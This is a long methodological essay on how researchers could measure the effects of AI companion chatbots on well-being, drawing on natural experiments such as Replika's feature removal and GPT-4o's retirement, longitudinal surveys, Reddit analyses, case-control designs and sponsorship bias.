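Japan had a shortage of game consoles from 2020 to 2022, and shops used lotteries to decide who could buy one, according to Scimex's *Video games may level up your mental health*. This is closer to a true experiment than the Facebook rollout because the winners were chosen at random. In *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022*, Egami and colleagues (2024) combined the lotteries with survey data from 97,602 people and found that owning a console reduced psychological distress and increased life satisfaction, by 0.1 to 0.6 SD.

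The large sample is a little misleading, because most of those people can't have entered a lottery for any given console. A diagram in Osaka University's *Video gaming improves mental well-being, landmark study finds* (2024) shows 1,773 people in the Nintendo Switch lottery analysis.

The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that the people being compared entered equally often, since a keen gamer who enters ten lotteries is more likely to win than someone who enters one. The second is that winning affects well-being only through the console, which would be false if winning itself pleased people or losing annoyed them. The third is that few losers bought a console from a reseller, since those purchases shrink the difference between the groups.

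An effect of 0.6 SD is ten times the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks. It is hard to believe that a console would help that much in an ordinary year, but a smaller benefit is quite plausible during a pandemic, when people had little else to do. Josh McGiff, a lecturer at the University of Limerick, told the Science Media Centre that the paper did not address long-term effects or how much people had played before.

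The benefits also differed between consoles. The PlayStation 5 helped adults and men more, while the Switch helped minors more, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. Results for one AI companion may likewise not apply to another.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

There has been no lottery of this kind for AI companions, but companies have often removed features. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". The event is useful for research because its timing had nothing to do with an American adult user's state of mind.

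De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. To allow for seasonal changes, the researchers compared the results with the same weeks of 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 and fell by one point after the same date in 2022, a difference of 12 points.

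This is convincing evidence that the change upset people on Reddit, but weaker evidence about Replika's users as a whole. The number of posts per day quadrupled, so many of the later posts probably came from people who wrote because they were angry, while contented users had no new reason to write. The share of negative posts can therefore rise far more than distress among users. De Freitas and his co-authors acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation.

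They followed it with an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those told that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. If the company also offered to restore the old companion, the score fell to 39. The experiment isolates a cause, but imagining a loss may be quite different from living through one.

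According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), De Freitas's newer study covers 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the 30 days after the Replika change. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. The starting figures differ presumably because the two analyses covered different days or classified posts differently. The apparent effect is nearly twice as large in the newer study, which is a good reason to publish the classification rules before looking at the data.

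### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many users found warmer. Boles reports that the share of ChatGPT posts that were negative rose from 20% to 33%. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time and then retired it on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that by then 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which would be several hundred thousand people.

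Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest and found that people described losing the model much as they would the death of a friend, The Decoder reports. The posts came from 381 accounts over nine days. They are good evidence of how protesters felt, but users who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 would not have used the hashtag.

The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* has the same weakness, but to a greater degree. Its organisers recruited through the protest hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and told people their answers would support advocacy. People who felt that GPT-4o had transformed their lives therefore had a strong reason to take part.

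*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the models instead of the users. It scored 2,100 replies to emotionally difficult conversations and found no statistically significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. The change users reported could still be real, because the comparison used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o, and a user may miss a companion's humour or pet names even if the new model is equally empathetic.

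No study appears to have compared how well-being changed among GPT-4o's daily users and users of other models after GPT-4o's final retirement. OpenAI could easily have done this, since it knew who the daily users were and announced the retirement date in January. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because people who stayed with GPT-4o for six months after GPT-5 arrived were probably among its most attached users, and their moods may have been changing differently from everyone else's.

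Outside researchers have to move quickly to study such events. When the companion app Soulmate announced that it would close in about a week, Syracuse University researcher Jaime Banks got ethics approval in roughly 24 hours, according to Scientific American. Banks collected accounts from 58 users, many of whom described the closure as a death. Researchers who want more than users' accounts need an approved plan and a panel of users before the next announcement.

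### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, after plaintiffs in several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited them to two hours a day. The full ban took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

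The published evidence is mostly testimony. One teenager wrote "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, describes users who accepted the need for safeguards but objected to losing emotional and creative support along with sexual content. These accounts can help in designing restrictions, but they can't show whether teenagers slept better, saw more of their friends or became more depressed, and no study appears to have measured those outcomes.

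*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a general estimate. It pooled 19 disruptions, including changes at Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI, and analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as comparisons. After a typical disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, about 1.11% would do so afterwards.

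Of the two most worrying results, the one for anxiety is firmer, because the uncertainty range for suicidal expression runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. Unless a platform had closed or cut off access completely, the researchers included a change only if they found a record of users reacting badly, so their results will overstate the distress that a typical change causes. They also stopped counting 14 days after each event, so their figures describe only the immediate shock.

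### Loss is not the reverse of use

We can't tell from this grief whether companions were doing people good or had made them dangerously dependent. The invented scores below show average well-being for two groups who use a companion for a year and then lose it.

| | Before the companion | After a year with it | A month after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion helps | 50 | 54 | 44 | 50 |
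| The companion harms | 50 | 46 | 36 | 50 |

Well-being falls by ten points in both groups when they lose the companion, although using it had raised well-being by four points in one group and lowered it by four in the other. A researcher who collects data only from shortly before the removal until a month afterward will see the same drop in both groups. That drop doesn't show whether the companion was helping or harming them, just as feeling terrible after quitting cigarettes doesn't show that smoking made someone happy.

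The effect of stopping also depends on how people stop. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break from AI made people less lonely, and participants also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends and colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. This doesn't contradict the Replika result, because the circumstances were different. Zhao's participants used AI mainly for work, had agreed to the break for $40 a week, and knew when it would end. A Replika user whose partner rejected him overnight had lost a companion, hadn't agreed to the change, and didn't know whether it would end.

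Evidence about loss is still relevant to a launch. If OpenAI releases adult mode and a regulator later forces it to withdraw the feature, users' grief will be one of the harms of launching it. A trial that measures only the effect of use will miss that harm.

### Natural experiments by design

A developer could deliberately create such an experiment by releasing adult mode region by region in random order, so that it doesn't systematically start with places that were already changing. The number of regions matters more than the number of users. With a million users in two regions, a single local event could still explain a difference in outcomes between them, whereas with forty regions such events will tend to balance out. A regional release would also capture effects on people who never use the feature, such as changes in dating. The developer would have to check how many people in the waiting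 regions get around the restriction or use a rival product.

The company could run a lottery for early access, like the Japanese console lotteries, and avoid their main weaknesses by allowing one entry per person and surveying entrants before the draw. If the losers wait a year for access, this becomes the delayed-access trial described earlier, and entrants should give the same informed consent.

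A company could also randomize the order in which people lose a feature. If it has to retire a model, for example, it could give everyone notice, then withdraw the model from randomly chosen groups over three months. People who still had the model would serve as a comparison group for those who had lost it, although dread of their own turn might lower their scores too. Staggering the removal would not be acceptable if the company was removing the feature because it was dangerous.

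### Just above and just below a limit

Replika created another natural experiment in March 2023, when it restored the option of erotic role-play only for people who had signed up before 1 February. Someone who joined on 31 January was probably much like someone who joined a day later, but only the first could get the old companion back. Researchers could compare people just on either side of the cutoff, a method called a regression discontinuity design. This would reveal little about lasting attachment, since everyone near the cutoff had joined only days before the feature disappeared.

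An age limit also creates a natural experiment. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, users who had turned 18 a month earlier kept their companions, while users who were a month short of 18 lost theirs. These two groups should otherwise be very similar, so a sudden jump in average well-being at age 18 could be an effect of the ban.

Other things also change at 18. In many countries people can vote, buy alcohol or join a dating app, and some leave school. Researchers can account for this by also measuring the jump at 18 before the ban and subtracting it. A harder problem is that the younger user gets her companions back after a month, so the comparison estimates the effect of losing them for a few weeks. To study the effect of losing them for a full year, researchers would have to compare 17-year-olds with 19-year-olds, who differ in many more ways.

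People on either side of an age limit also have to receive different products. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, so it now has a limit at 18 that researchers could study. In tests with more than 4,000 prompts, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play but that several other protections failed. ChatGPT also still restricts erotica for adults. If 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds have nearly the same conversations, researchers could find no difference between the two groups even if those conversations do harm.

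### Errors in estimating age

Companies often don't know how old their users are. Character.AI uses software to estimate users' ages from their conversations and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes signing up with a false age as easy.

Suppose the software treats 12% of minors as adults, the figure reported for OpenAI's, and wrongly restricts 8% of adults. Then 92% of people just over 18 and 12% of those just under have full access. The gap in access is 80 percentage points instead of 100, so a true effect of two points on well-being appears as 1.6. Researchers can correct the estimate by dividing by 0.8, but they need about 56% more people for the same precision.

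However, the errors will be much worse than average near the age limit. Software can often tell a 13-year-old from a 40-year-old by how they write, but people don't start writing differently the day they turn 18. If the software gives full access to 48% of users a month below the limit and 52% of those a month above it, the gap is only four percentage points. The study would then need 625 times as many people as it would with perfect age checks, which makes the comparison useless in practice.

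Researchers should group people by their true date of birth, not by whether they got past the age limit. Comparing 17-year-olds who got past it with those who were shut out would reintroduce self-selection, because a teenager who lies about her age to keep her AI boyfriend is probably more attached to him than one who doesn't lie. Teenagers may be more willing to give their true date of birth to a university than to the company they lied to.

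The company could also use the software's own cut-off. If it restricts every account that the software scores as less than 50% likely to belong to an adult, accounts scored at 49% and 51% should be very similar, yet they get different chatbots. Some restricted adults will then prove their age and regain access, but the analysis should still count them as restricted. The result would apply only to teenagers and adults whose age is hard to tell from their writing.

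## Following existing users and studying rare severe harms

Most research on AI companions has surveyed existing users about their well-being. Such surveys cost little, expose nobody to a new risk, and reach people with real attachments, whom the trials have largely missed. But the results of single surveys have been contradictory. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely, although the more dependent users were lonelier. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional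 support.

All three may describe their own participants accurately. An older person in Guangzhou who tries a chatbot for company may be unusually active and curious, while an American with few friends may try one because nothing else has worked. A single survey can't separate the chatbot's effects from existing differences between people who chose to use it and people who didn't.

### Change within a person

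Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers compare each person with themselves over time. In this invented example, two people report their weekly hours with an AI companion and rate their loneliness from 0 to 10.

| | January | May | September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, hours | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Ana, loneliness | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben, hours | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben, loneliness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

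A survey in any one of these months would show that Ana uses the companion more and is lonelier. But both became less lonely as their use rose, by one point for every two extra hours. Higher use therefore goes with more loneliness when the two people are compared, but with less loneliness when each person is followed over time.

Researchers isolate the change within each person by subtracting that person's average from their scores. Ana's hours become −2, 0 and +2, and her loneliness becomes +1, 0 and −1. The subtraction gives the same figures for Ben. Ana's shyness can't explain the pattern, because she was equally shy all year.

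This does not control for confounders that change over time. Ana may have joined a choir in April, become less lonely, and spent more time telling her companion about the people she met. It also does not show whether the change in use or the change in loneliness came first. Researchers therefore check whether unusually heavy use in one survey predicts unusual loneliness in the next, and whether unusual loneliness predicts heavier use. The usual models for this require at least three surveys. The gap between surveys also matters, because surveys four months apart will miss a low mood that lasts a weekend.

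### A year of chatbots and loneliness

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). At each survey, 26 to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

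People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant fall in connection.

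In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that people's sense of their social connections is fairly stable, so a chatbot is more likely to affect how isolated they feel. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence of harm then depends on one question about isolation, in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory.

The surveys also asked about major life events, which was useful because a breakup could both make someone lonely and lead them to use a chatbot. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the results. A gradual slide into depression could still explain them, since it wouldn't appear on a list of life events.

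The French experiment makes it more believable that AI use increases loneliness, because participants asked to confide in an AI also became lonelier. But neither study focused on intimate use. Folk and Dunn's "social purposes" included asking for advice about life decisions, so a man who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user. Dunn says nobody knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

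### How to read the Character.AI study

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed adult users of Character.AI for about a year. According to the subtitle, sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". This would be much-needed long-term evidence, so the claim is worth checking step by step.

The researchers recruited 1,182 American users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They measured how intensively participants used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how readily they confided in them, and asked six questions about well-being. After an average of 362 days, 439 of the participants answered again.

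The study lost 63% of its participants, most of whom had left Prolific and could not be invited. Of the roughly 480 people the team could still reach, about 92% returned. The people who returned still differed from those who didn't. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each additional standard deviation (SD) of intensity at the start, and by about 27% for each additional SD of well-being.

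Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 at the start of the study and 4.41 a year later. At least part of the fall is probably due to who came back. The first average covers all 1,182 participants, while the second covers only the 439 who returned, and they had tended to be less happy from the start. The two averages alone therefore don't show that a year on Character.AI made people less satisfied.

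Attrition can also distort the link between use and well-being. If heavy users who feel fine stop answering surveys while unhappy ones continue, use will look harmful among those who remain. The team corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, partly from how many earlier tasks they had completed on Prolific. The correction assumes that the number of tasks has no other connection with well-being, which is doubtful because someone who fills in hundreds of paid surveys may be out of work.

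Chatbot use at the start, on its own, predicted very little about well-being a year later. After adjusting for starting well-being and later use, the direct link between starting intensity and later well-being was −0.03 and not statistically significant. The paper's case depends on an indirect link. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who used them intensively a year later had lower well-being. Multiplying those two associations gives −0.03 for intensity, and −0.02 each for companionship and confiding.

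These indirect links are statistically significant but tiny. A figure of −0.03 means that someone one standard deviation above average in starting intensity would move from the 50th to about the 49th percentile of well-being by this route. For intensity, the direct estimate is the same size as the indirect one but isn't significant, because the study estimated it less precisely. The results therefore don't show that the harm runs only through continued use.

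The most serious problem is that the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so the indirect link could reflect reverse causation. Although the surveys were a year apart, the most important part of the argument relies on data from a single day.

The claim about human interaction has the same weakness. People who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the study measured time with other people only at follow-up, so it can't show whether that time had fallen. Some participants may have replaced friends with chatbots, and others may have had few friends all along.

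Zhang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the timing of use. They simulated use at points between the two surveys by mixing each person's starting and final scores. The link between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, but weakened as they gave more weight to the starting score. Reverse causation would produce that pattern, but so would harm that came mainly from recent chatbot use. A third survey would help much more than a simulation, because researchers could test whether use in the first survey predicted less time with people in the second and lower well-being in the third.

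Half of the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began. People whom the app had quickly upset or bored had probably left, and any early change in mood was already part of the starting score. A developer can avoid this by surveying people when they sign up.

Finally, only 3.6% of the 331 people who still used chatbots at follow-up, or about twelve people, described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study provides almost no evidence about these relationships. It provides fairly good evidence that heavy use of Character.AI persists and often becomes more personal, but only weak evidence that this use lowers well-being.

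### The same problems elsewhere

Suh and colleagues' follow-up of 114 adults, which linked motives for using AI to later problematic use, has the same timing problem. The researchers measured problematic use and the use of AI to manage feelings in the same survey, and acknowledge that they can't tell which came first. They measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when the study began.

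The pattern of attrition was different in that study, where 74% of the people who dropped out had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Character.AI users with higher well-being, however, were more likely to drop out. Researchers therefore can't assume that dropouts are always the worst affected, or always the people who have recovered and moved on.

Dropout can affect even randomised experiments, because random assignment can't guarantee that the people who remain in each group are still comparable. The OpenAI and MIT team recruited 2,539 people for its month-long trial, and 981 completed it, according to Phang and colleagues.

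### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Researchers can read social media posts years after they were written, without needing anyone to answer a survey. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found people on a Replika forum who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

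The team compared Replika users with separate groups of people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, and films or cute animals. They matched users on how often they posted, the words they used and the distress they had expressed beforehand. After matching, they had 1,984 Replika users and 5,600 to 6,800 people in each comparison group. Software then classified posts for signs of loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and other outcomes.

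After their first Replika post, users' language became lonelier and more suicidal relative to all three groups, by about 4 to 6 lonely posts per thousand and about 6 to 14 posts per thousand with signs of suicidal thoughts. The paper also gives the difference in lonely language as a percentage, which ranges from 63 to 106%. A newspaper could report that Replika users' lonely language had doubled, although the change affected about one post in 200.

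The comparison groups help rule out the possibility that people posted more about loneliness merely because they had discovered chatbots, since ChatGPT users should then have done so too. But matching people on a year of posts can't account for a sudden change just before they start using Replika. A man whose wife has just left him may download Replika and write about loneliness for months, regardless of how the app affects him.

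The classifier may also be partly detecting the subject of the posts. The team trained it on a forum for lonely people, and someone who joins a Replika forum will naturally write about company, relationships and being alone. "I used to be lonely before I met my Replika" contains words about loneliness but describes an improvement. Repeating the analysis without posts from forums about AI would be an easy way to check this.

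Another weakness is that the study dates each person's use of Replika from their first post, though they may have started talking to it earlier. The team drew its users from posts written since January 2023, and Replika removed erotic role-play that February. Some people probably posted for the first time because they had just lost their companion's affection. For them, the study would measure the effect of losing that affection rather than the effect of using Replika.

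Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, and the interviews help to explain how harm might arise. One user no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Another rehearsed a difficult conversation with a fictional character before having it with a friend. Both accounts are plausible, but 18 interviews are too few to show which experience is more common.

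### What a developer sees in its logs

OpenAI had better information about use. For its study of the voice feature, it built a group of heavy users by adding anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 on a given day, then tracked emotional signals in their conversations for up to three months. These signals stayed level or declined for most users but increased steadily for a small number.

Some of the decline may be regression to the mean. A person is most likely to rank in the top 1,000 on an exceptional day, perhaps during a crisis, and the following weeks will usually be more ordinary. If emotional signals rise and fall with use, they would tend to decline even if the chatbot had no effect.

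The increases among a minority of users are harder to interpret, because some of the thousands of users will show an upward trend by chance. Phang and colleagues also say they lacked the information to tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases. OpenAI surveyed users only once, so it could track changes in their conversations but not in their well-being. Asking the same people the same five questions every few months would have made the logs far more useful.

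### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

No observational study can measure every confounder, but researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain the result. In the classic example, smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out in 1959 that a hidden trait could explain this only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest such a trait.

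In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simple version called the E-value. If users have RR times the risk of non-users,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If companion users are twice as likely as non-users to become depressed, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden factor could fully explain the doubling if it was 3.4 times as common among users and multiplied the risk of depression by 3.4. If users' risk is 1.2 times as high, the E-value falls to 1.7.

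Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on the subject. In the first example, the app had no effect, but loneliness was four times as common among users as among non-users and quadrupled the risk of depression. This alone made depression 1.8 times as common among users. Because lonely people seek out AI companions, a doubling of risk in a survey of companion users is much less convincing than it would be for a habit unrelated to loneliness.

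A weaker hidden factor could explain the Character.AI results. The direct and indirect links for intensity add up to about −0.06. As a rough guide, a hidden factor could produce this if, after accounting for everything the first survey captured, it correlated at 0.25 with chatbot use and −0.25 with later well-being. Depression that worsened during the year could easily have correlations that strong.

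A researcher can also test for an effect that a companion could not have had, such as a change in loneliness before people started using it. If people who start in June were already becoming lonelier between January and March, something else caused that change and may have continued after June.

### What one death or delusion can show

OpenAI's advisers were particularly worried about suicide, and families have sued the company over users' deaths. Doctors and journalists have also described people who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots. Researchers can learn almost nothing about such cases from average well-being scores.

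A detailed case can show that a product did something dangerous. If a chat log shows that a chatbot encouraged a man to kill himself, the company should fix the fault without waiting for statistics. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that it failed to block some content, usually because its software underestimated how serious the content was, and says it is working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

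It is much harder to show that the conversation caused the death. The man may have been suicidal before he opened the app, and nobody can observe what he would have done without it. The evidence for causation is stronger if someone had no history of mental illness, deteriorated as the conversations grew longer, recovered after stopping and relapsed after starting again. Recovery and relapse can't happen after a suicide, so those cases lack that evidence.

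Delusions need particular care because they have long incorporated the technology of their time. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was controlling their thoughts. A man who believes that ChatGPT is sending him secret messages might have believed the same of his radio a century ago. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply that he is right, so researchers should look closely at who introduced the delusional idea and whether the chatbot challenged it or elaborated on it.

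Lawsuits can reveal logs and internal company documents that outside researchers would not otherwise see, but the cases are a highly selective sample. A case reaches court only if relatives find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and persuade a lawyer that they can win. Both sides then choose the evidence that helps them.

If a million adults use a product and suicide kills one adult in 10,000 a year, about 100 users will die by suicide each year even if the product has no effect. The real US rate is somewhat higher. Many of those who die will have used the product in their last week, and some will have talked to it about dying.

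Lawsuits reveal only alleged harms, because people who believe a chatbot saved them don't sue. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Replika's users may be at unusually high risk, but the figure still can't be a count of deaths prevented, since it would mean 300 lives saved per 10,000 users and only about one adult in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. Many of the 3% may sincerely mean that the app helped them through suicidal thoughts.

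### What OpenAI's distress figures mean

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users active in a given week | People per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

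The company deserves credit for publishing these numbers, which show how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some people in any large group are suicidal or psychotic. Adding up the three rows would also count some people more than once.

OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with national surveys, in which about 1.5% of American adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, because it covers only a week. The share of users who show these signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people appear every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people appear each week. It could therefore be far below the national share or far above it. ChatGPT's users also come from many countries, and people can make a plan without mentioning it to ChatGPT.

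Trends are hard to interpret too. If ChatGPT became easier to confide in, more people might tell it that they wanted to die. The published rate would then rise even though nobody had become more suicidal, and some might have got help. OpenAI also warns that later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods will change.

The same software would be much more informative in the delayed-access trial described earlier, where OpenAI could compare the rate of suicidal conversations in the two groups. The company would still have to check whether sexual conversation had made people more willing to confide or caused the software to misread role-play.

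### Why an ordinary trial can't count deaths

Suppose that adult mode doubles the suicide rate from 1 to 2 per 10,000 people a year. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

The trial would therefore need about 470,000 people for a year. About 24 people would die by suicide in one group and 47 in the other.

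The trial of 8,000 people described earlier would offer adult mode to 4,000 of them. Even if adult mode doubled the suicide rate, there would be about a 45% chance that none of those 4,000 people died by suicide. If none did, the result would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 7.5 per 10,000, more than seven times the normal rate. A company could therefore truthfully report no suicides in its year-long trial and still have almost no evidence that adult mode is safe.

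Suicide attempts are worth counting because they are much more common than deaths, so a study needs fewer people to detect a change. If 0.6% of adults attempt suicide in a year, roughly the American rate, about 3,900 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. Detecting an increase of one fifth would take about 71,000 per group. A trial that excludes people at risk of suicide will record fewer attempts and need more participants. A product could also affect attempts more than deaths, or the reverse.

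### Starting with the people who were harmed

In a case-control study, researchers begin with people who have suffered the harm, find similar people who haven't, and compare what both groups did beforehand. This way, they don't have to follow hundreds of thousands of healthy people.

For psychosis, researchers might recruit 200 adults whom hospitals had just treated for a first episode, and 800 people of the same age and sex from the same areas. If 40 of the patients (20%) and 80 of the others (10%) had used an AI companion heavily, the odds of heavy use would be 40 to 160 among patients and 80 to 720 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so heavy users would have a little over twice the risk of psychosis. About 1,000 participants are enough to detect a doubling of risk if 10% of the comparison group uses a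 companion heavily.

Relying on families' memories can bias the comparison. A family trying to understand a son's breakdown will search the past year for causes and remember the chatbot, while healthy people's families have no reason to think about it. Researchers should use chat logs instead wherever patients and companies agree to provide them.

Timing is an even bigger problem, because psychosis often develops over months, during which people sleep badly, avoid their friends and perhaps talk to a chatbot all night. In that case, the illness would have caused the chatbot use. Researchers should therefore look at use before the first symptoms, not just in the weeks before the patient went to hospital.

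They can also compare each patient with himself, using a case-crossover design. If he talked to his companion for five hours a day in the week before the crisis and one hour a day in the same week of previous months, his personality can't explain the difference, though growing distress still could. The design is therefore better suited to sudden triggers, such as a model update or the loss of a companion, than to gradually increasing use.

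### Health records and incident registers

Linking usage data to health records would let researchers count serious harms across a very large group. In Denmark, for example, everyone has a personal number that connects their records of hospital treatment, prescriptions and death. With users' consent, a developer could send a trusted organisation a list of who had used an AI companion and how much. That organisation would match the list to health records and give researchers a file without names.

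Record linkage is manageable even with 470,000 people because nobody has to answer a survey. It also finds people who stopped answering surveys because they were in hospital or had died. However, it misses anyone who never sought treatment, and it doesn't remove the confounding in comparisons of users with non-users. Linkage is most valuable when combined with random assignment or a staggered release. If adult mode were released region by region, for example, researchers could compare hospital admissions for psychosis in regions that had adult mode with admissions in regions still waiting for it.

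Linkage can only count harms that researchers have thought to look for. Medicine uses incident registers to notice unexpected ones. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects of drugs. A similar register for AI could accept reports from clinicians, families, users and companies. Each report should include the product and version, how long the person had used it, any earlier illness, and whether the symptoms eased when the conversations stopped. The person receiving the report should also ask the company to preserve the logs, because automatic deletion could destroy the best evidence.

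Researchers can't calculate the rate of a harm from a register, because most incidents go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people were exposed. A famous lawsuit can also triple the number of reports in a week. Analysts partly compensate by comparing the share of reports that mention a given harm across apps. For example, delusions might appear in 30 of 200 reports about one app (15%) and 50 of 1,000 reports about other apps (5%). The app may be causing delusions, it may attract people who are prone to them, or news coverage may have prompted more people to report them. A case-control study could help distinguish these explanations.

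## Who should run and pay for the research

Nearly every useful study of ChatGPT's adult mode would need OpenAI's help. Only OpenAI can give a random half of the adults who ask for the feature access to it and see how they use it. Outside researchers can recruit Replika users or build their own chatbot, but they can't randomise anything inside ChatGPT. Even a study that uses hospital records has to start with a list of users that only OpenAI holds.

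The company is also a poor judge of its own product, since it gains from a reassuring result and may be sued over a worrying one. Even if its researchers are honest, their managers may still decide which studies to start, extend or leave unpublished.

A company can mislead people by publishing only some of its honest studies. Suppose adult mode lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations (SD), and the company runs five trials of 500 people each. Each trial has about a 13% chance of showing no fall in well-being, so there is a 51% chance that at least one of the five will show none. If the company publishes only that one, readers will see a properly randomised trial and wrongly conclude that adult mode does not lower well-being.

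### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on how company funding affects research comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review updated in 2017, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

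Sponsored studies assigned and followed up participants about as well as the others, and did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias miss whatever is responsible. One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. A company can test its drug against a weak rival, or against too low a dose of a good one, in an otherwise flawless trial. A developer could similarly pick whichever comparison makes its chatbot look best.

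Companies may mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising, which could explain some of the gap without bias. The review also has little evidence on harm, the main worry with AI companions. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. Their combined estimate was so uncertain that sponsored studies could be anywhere from less likely to more than twice as likely to report favourable results than independent ones.

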